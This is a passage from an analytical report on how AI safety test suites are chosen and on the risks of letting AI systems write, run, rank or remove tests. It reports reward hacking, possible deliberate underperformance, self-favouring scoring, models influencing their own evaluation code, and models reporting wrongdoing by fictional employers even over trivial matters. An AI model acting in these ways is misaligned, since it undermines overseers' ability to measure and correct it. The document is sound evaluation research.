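Speed conflicts with stability. The EU's drafters took eight months to go from first draft to final list, but no signatory can drop a risk from that list the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Scharpf describes the same tension in constitutions, where giving more people a veto prevents abuses of power but makes it harder to act.

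A veto could apply only to removing risks from the list, however. A regulator could let companies add a risk immediately but require outside review and published reasons before they remove one. The list would tend to grow, and testers would have to divide their time between old risks and new ones. Companies would also need to remain free to replace individual tests. Anthropic, for example, can drop a DNA-screening test with a faulty grader and still test for biological risks. Some replacements will still make it harder to compare models over time, as when Arena changed one definition and many models changed position on its list.

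The last compromise is between testing many dangers and testing a few thoroughly. Going by METR's figures, one laboratory trial costs nearly five times as much as writing a test like the Virology Capabilities Test. Suppose a cheap test has a 50% chance of detecting a danger that is present, and a thorough test has a 90% chance but costs five times as much. For the same money, a developer can test five dangers cheaply or one thoroughly. If all five are equally likely and equally serious, the cheap tests are better because they catch half of the dangers present on average, while the thorough test catches 18%.

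The thorough test is better only if the danger it covers matters more than 1.25 times as much as the other four combined, counting both likelihood and severity. Someone who worries mainly about pandemics may well think it does, but someone who worries about discrimination or children's mental health probably won't, even if they accept all the experts' estimates.

The answer also depends on how good the cheap tests are. If they detected a danger only 10% of the time, the thorough test would be better even with five equally important dangers. The questionnaire about a model's wishes, which was the EU dashboard's only test for loss of control, may be about that weak. A suite of such tests would cover every category on the list but miss most of the dangers.

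## Whether AI systems can set the priorities

Developers already use AI systems to test other AI systems, and could also ask them to choose what the tests measure. They could hand over five jobs: running tests, writing them, proposing new categories, ranking the categories, and deciding, without human approval, what enters or leaves the suite. People can often spot a badly written test, but they may never notice that an AI system left out a whole category.

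### Running the tests

An automated auditor is an AI system that designs and runs tests on another. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a "seed instruction" describing what to investigate, such as whether a model will deceive a user to reach its goal. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model scores the conversations and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models.

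Anthropic has since used Petri to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, but people still supply the subjects. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

An auditor's results can depend heavily on what it receives besides the seed. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audit two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5 itself, on coding work. The auditors received either nothing extra, a real codebase to draw on, or records of how the tested model had behaved on a related benchmark. The researchers ran about 20 audits of each kind, and three other models scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows average scores for reward hacking, which here means using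 improper workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

| Auditor and tested model | Nothing extra | Codebase | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 testing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 testing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 was both the auditor and the tested model, its score for reward hacking was 1.3 or 9.1 depending on what the researchers gave the auditor. Across all four pairs of auditor and tested model, providing the codebase cut the odds of a higher score by about 72%, while providing the benchmark records multiplied them by about 25. Most of that increase remained when the auditor got only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that a clearer description of the behaviour mattered more than the records. The increase disappeared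 when the researchers described reward hacking in different words. They found no consistent effect on scores for sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

A developer who ran only one of these versions would have no particular reason to doubt the score. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on any of them.

An auditor can also drift from the behaviour it was asked to test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make Petri's conversations look more like real use. A second copy of the tested model criticised each message the auditor drafted, and the auditor revised it. The conversations became more realistic but followed the seed instructions less closely. When GPT-5.5 wrote the criticism, it considered the purpose of the test only about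 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers noticed the drift because they had added a score for it. Without that score, the test could gradually have come to measure a different behaviour under the same name.

Developers also use models to maintain the software that runs the tests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals and had found no evidence of any. But the model may have helped debug some of the tests behind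 that finding, which makes it less reassuring. Unintentional errors could also distort results, for example if a code change counted crashed runs as passes.

### Writing the tests

Researchers have had models write tests since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues discovered sycophancy this way. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent tool. A researcher describes a behaviour, and AI models write scenarios that might bring it out, act them out with the tested model and score the results. In only a few days, the team used the tool to build tests of four behaviours and run them on 16 models.

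To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten odd habits. Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from ordinary ones. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much. Across 40 conversations, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect. These are good results for measuring a behaviour that someone has already named, but they don't show whether Bloom would detect one that nobody had described.

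Which model writes the scenarios can also affect what a test covers. When the team asked for 100 political questions, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried. A person could notice this by reading the questions, especially alongside another model's, but it would be much harder to notice in a set of 100,000.

Some mistakes arise when a model simulates people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an influence-campaign test of a version of the model without its usual safeguards. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive in the card, partly because the targets were simulated and real people might react differently.

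In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) held 15 consultation sessions with three e-commerce practitioners and sorted auditing tasks into ones AI should do alone, ones it should assist with, and ones reserved for people. They then built a system for testing a shopping chatbot. AI models suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while people chose which attacks to send, decided what counted as a failure and submitted the reports.

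The 71 people who tried the system had an average attack success rate of 4.0% without AI assistance and 14.2% with it. With assistance, they also tried a wider range of attacks. But they often accepted the AI's flags and draft reports with little change, and its suggestions influenced what they tried next. People who are given the final decision may therefore not examine the AI's work closely.

### Proposing new categories

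People came up with most of the subjects in the tests above. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It recommends looking for ideas in real incidents and other safety research, and discussing them with colleagues. Researchers then draft seeds, try them on a few models and discard those that seem redundant or uninformative.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) gave an AI model more freedom to propose tasks. The method starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. A "scientist" model looks at a random sample from the archive and proposes a new task. It discards the proposal if it judges the task too similar to existing ones. Otherwise, a "subject" model attempts the task, and the result goes into the archive for later rounds to build on.

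With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about 10 cents per task. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Surprisingly, GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat". About a fifth of its proposals still counted as new at the end.

However, the researchers asked for interesting new tasks, not for harms. The tasks they describe are mostly puzzles, code, mathematics, writing and legal questions. Finding out that a model can write a moving letter is different from realising that someone could use such letters to defraud lonely people. The researchers also left it to the model to judge which tasks were new, so readers of the archive see only the tasks that passed this filter.

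| System | What people supply | What AI models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Petri | Seed instructions and the behaviours to score | Situations, conversations and scores |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour, with examples if wanted | Scenarios, conversations and scores |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Trivial starting tasks and a request for new ones | Subjects, tasks and most of the scores |
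| Park and colleagues' shopping tests | Eight kinds of failure, 12 kinds of attack, and final judgements | Suggested attacks, flags, draft reports and summaries |

An automated auditor can still find behaviour that deserves its own category. While running Petri's first seeds, Anthropic saw several models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for. Some did so even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic had already seen this behaviour, so Petri did not discover it, but the example shows how a test can lead people to a subject it was not designed to study. People then had to recognise that the behaviour mattered and design further tests.

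Nobody is likely to notice a missing proposal, which makes it much more serious than a poor one, which does little harm because someone can read it and reject it.

### A check with hidden categories

A developer could try to measure how many categories an AI system misses by hiding a list of known categories and asking the system to propose its own. In an invented example, the system proposes 17 of the 20 known categories, or 85%.

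With only 20 categories, the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range for a proportion p from n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If the developer hid 20 categories and the system proposed 17 of them, the range would be about 64% to 95%, so the system might miss anywhere from about one category in twenty to more than one in three. If it proposed 170 of 200 hidden categories, the range would narrow to about 79% to 89%.

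The developer would also need to limit the number of proposals, since a system that listed 5,000 harms might cover nearly all 20 hidden categories by sheer volume. Someone would have to decide in advance what counts as a match, such as whether "mental health" is close enough to emotional reliance on chatbots.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the system can identify unknown categories. Its training data probably includes papers, company policies and news reports that discuss the known categories, so it may be remembering them. Nobody has written about unknown categories in the same way. Testing on more known categories would make the estimate of recall more precise but would not solve this problem.

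A better check would use harms that people discovered after the system's training data ended. Lu and colleagues make a similar argument about failures that GPT-4o found in a version of Llama 3 released after GPT-4o's training data ended, although they acknowledge that people already knew smaller models could fail in some of these ways. A developer could ask Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, whose knowledge ends in June 2026, to propose categories without web access, then check whether those categories cover the July attack on Hugging Face. But researchers had discussed AI agents that break into computers long before July, so this would still partly test memory.

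There are also few truly new harms to test with. If a system proposed three out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be about 23% to 88%. All five would be harms that people eventually noticed, so a system might do well on them and still miss harms that are harder for people to see.

### Ranking the categories

None of the systems in the table decides how much of a safety suite to devote to each risk. In the shopping tests, an AI model groups the findings, but Park and colleagues leave people to decide which ones matter.

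A model that writes tests can still influence the ranking, because writing more tests on some subjects than on others affects which faults look important. Anthropic says that Petri's average scores depend on how many seeds could bring out each behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose the model being tested deceives only in scenarios that tempt it to, and in half of those. If 10 of Petri's 181 seeds offer that temptation, its overall rate of deception is about 3%. If 40 do, the rate is about 11%, even though the model hasn't changed.

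A model that ranked categories directly might give the most weight to those that researchers write about most. A person who disagreed with the ranking would find it hard to prove wrong, because ranking harms involves value judgements.

An AI system could be more useful here if people decided how much weight to give each harm. A parent, a virologist and a bank's security chief could each set their own weights, and the system could show how the suite would change in each case. They could then see which of their disagreements affected the tests.

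### Changing the suite without approval

None of the developers discussed here has published an arrangement that lets an AI system add or remove whole categories of tests without human approval. Letting a system add tests would be fairly safe, since an unnecessary test only wastes money and time. Removing tests is riskier because the suite loses coverage.

An AI system told to save effort might drop every test that recent models pass easily. This makes sense for tests of ability, where a perfect score only means that the company needs harder questions. Anthropic, for example, said that Opus 4.6 had scored about 100% on one of its cyber benchmarks and that its current cyber tests could no longer track progress. But dropping tests of whether a model refuses to help with a crime would remove protection wherever models had recently behaved well.

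### Breadth, speed and cost

AI systems could cover more capabilities than human experts at much lower cost. At 10 cents each, the 1,330 tasks from Automated Capability Discovery would cost about $133. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $1,240 per original question. This comparison favours the AI system, because the virologists' questions were difficult, while GPT-4o mostly wrote tasks that ordinary people could judge. The automatic scores in Automated Capability Discovery also agreed less well with human judgements on very difficult tasks, where a developer would most need reliable scores.

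Speed matters because, as Anthropic notes, tests usually take a long time to develop and can then go out of date. Bloom can produce new scenarios for each model. Delegation also spares human testers some unpleasant work, since looking for harmful answers may involve inventing disturbing requests and reading the results.

Models are also getting better at research. Models released in 2024 proposed the tasks in Automated Capability Discovery, and current ones would presumably propose more sophisticated tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has improved at mathematical and scientific reasoning, but still considers the model well below its human researchers. These improvements support giving AI systems a larger role in proposing and writing tests, but not necessarily in ranking harms.

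### Blind spots that models share

Using two AI systems is a good way to catch mistakes only if they make different ones. If both learned from similar text, their lists could agree closely and still leave out many of the same harms, as in the example of the two like-minded groups.

Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs with GPT-4o produced similar collections of tasks, so asking the same model again may not help much. Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. These covered much of the same ground as GPT-4o's, with some unusual additions such as invented languages and biology inspired by quantum physics. Models from different developers therefore propose somewhat different tasks, but this comparison cannot show which harms both models miss.

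Park and colleagues warn that automated attackers might reproduce the blind spots of the models they test. In their study, the AI assistants and the shopping chatbot all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. If those models had the same error about a dietary supplement, for example, the chatbot could repeat it and the assistant might not flag it, leaving the human tester to catch it alone.

People share blind spots too, and a large model has at least learned from text in many languages and professions. But that text contains much less from people who rarely write online, and the model may leave out their problems unless someone asks about them. The most useful second list might come from nurses, farmers or prison officers instead of another model.

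### Whose interests the auditor serves

A model that helps test itself may have a stake in the result, and it could favour answers like its own without planning to. *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that some older Claude models gave conversations higher scores when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. A model might also deliberately underperform or mislead its testers, although Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1.

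The small bias in newer models is encouraging, but it concerns the scoring of finished conversations. Choosing what to test gives a model more influence, because if it never proposes a test of some behaviour, there will be no conversation to score. Developers could respond by using a different model to choose the tests, or by not telling the model which one it will examine. Gupta and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 more often recognised a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option when it had more time to reason. This is useful, but developers can't rely on a model to disqualify itself every time.

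The company that controls the auditor has a more familiar conflict of interest. It trains the auditor, writes its instructions and decides what information it gets. The experiment with codebases and benchmark records shows that such choices can greatly change a score even when the tested model stays the same. A company under pressure to release a model could try several reasonable setups and publish the most favourable result.

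A developer's safeguards can also stop its model from auditing some subjects. Slater and colleagues had to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol's audits of harmful compliance from their analysis because two of the three versions triggered refusals over a "possible cybersecurity risk". The safeguards may have been sensible, but they meant that OpenAI's rules for customers limited what outsiders could test on other companies' models.

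Open tools partly answer this concern. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as neutral. *Inspect Petri*, a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team, includes more than 170 scenarios and lets users write their own. Anyone can rerun an audit with a different auditor. But a company's private choice of scenarios can still be biased even if the tool is neutral, and Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview used several times as many scenarios as Petri includes.

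### Omissions and responsibility

Even when an automated auditor looks for a particular behaviour, a low score may mean that the auditor didn't find a situation that triggers it. Anthropic cautions that this may partly explain the differences between models in one of its searches, because the researchers had tailored many details to the models they were working with. The problem is worse when a whole category is missing from the suite.

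Outsiders can't see what people leave out either, but an AI system's omissions could be easier to trace. A developer can save every category the system proposes and every reason it gives for rejecting one. People rarely keep such a complete record of a conversation in which someone mentions a risk and the group moves on. An outsider could search the system's record for harms it considered and dropped, but the record wouldn't include those it never considered. The stated reasons might also not reflect how the system reached its decision.

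Responsibility is harder to delegate to an AI system. If an official leaves child safety out of a test, a parliament can question the official and voters can remove the government, but an AI system can't lose an election or pay damages. A company could answer that its staff remain responsible when they use AI. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safety standard the model required, regardless of how much AI had helped other staff.

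This answer works if the responsible people understand what they are approving. It is much weaker if they sign off on a list of 500 AI-written tests that they received the night before a release. The people who accepted draft reports in the shopping study were working on a fairly simple product, and a frontier model's safety suite is much harder to check. Naming a responsible person gives the public someone to blame afterwards, but it prevents mistakes only if that person has the time and knowledge to refuse approval.

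### Safeguards on delegation

Developers can use models from several companies. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic used two auditors, one of its own and one from OpenAI, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Averaging the judges' scores makes sense because one of them may be mistaken. But it would be better for people to review every new category that any model proposes, because a majority vote would reject the unusual ideas that make a second or third model worth using. Models trained on similar text may still all miss the same harm.

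A person should approve every removal of a test from the suite. To make the approval meaningful, the developer could keep tests by default, limit how many removals one person reviews in a day, and ask for each test's most recent results and an example of what it has caught. The developer could also occasionally propose a plainly bad removal to see whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers approve most of these, their approval provides little protection.

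Publishing the reasons for each choice would help outsiders find mistakes the reviewer missed. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that even a rigorous evaluation can mislead people if its report is selective or obscure. It recommends disclosing who the auditors are, what they examined and why, who reviewed the work, and who can see the results. For an automated audit, the disclosure should also include the auditor model, its instructions and any extra material it received. Gupta and colleagues also ask people who cite a Bloom score to give the settings that produced it.

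The four practitioners who examined results from Park and colleagues' system wanted to know what the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce an attack after fixing the problem, and how well the auditing agents worked. Four people can't represent the profession, but their questions are sensible.

Finally, a developer could reserve part of the suite for tests that no AI system chooses. Nurses, teachers, security specialists and people who have reported failures could each choose a share of these tests. They should write their lists before seeing the AI's suggestions, because the shopping study suggests that seeing them first would influence their own ideas. AI systems could still help run the tests.

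The tests reserved for people would also help the developer keep checking the AI's choices. Suppose people choose 200 of a suite's 1,000 tests, and their tests reveal ten kinds of failure in a new model. If the AI's 800 tests cover nine of the ten, the developer has some reason to trust its choices. Ten is a small number, though, and the comparison would not show harms that both sets of tests missed. If the AI's tests cover only four, the developer should let people choose a larger share of the next suite.
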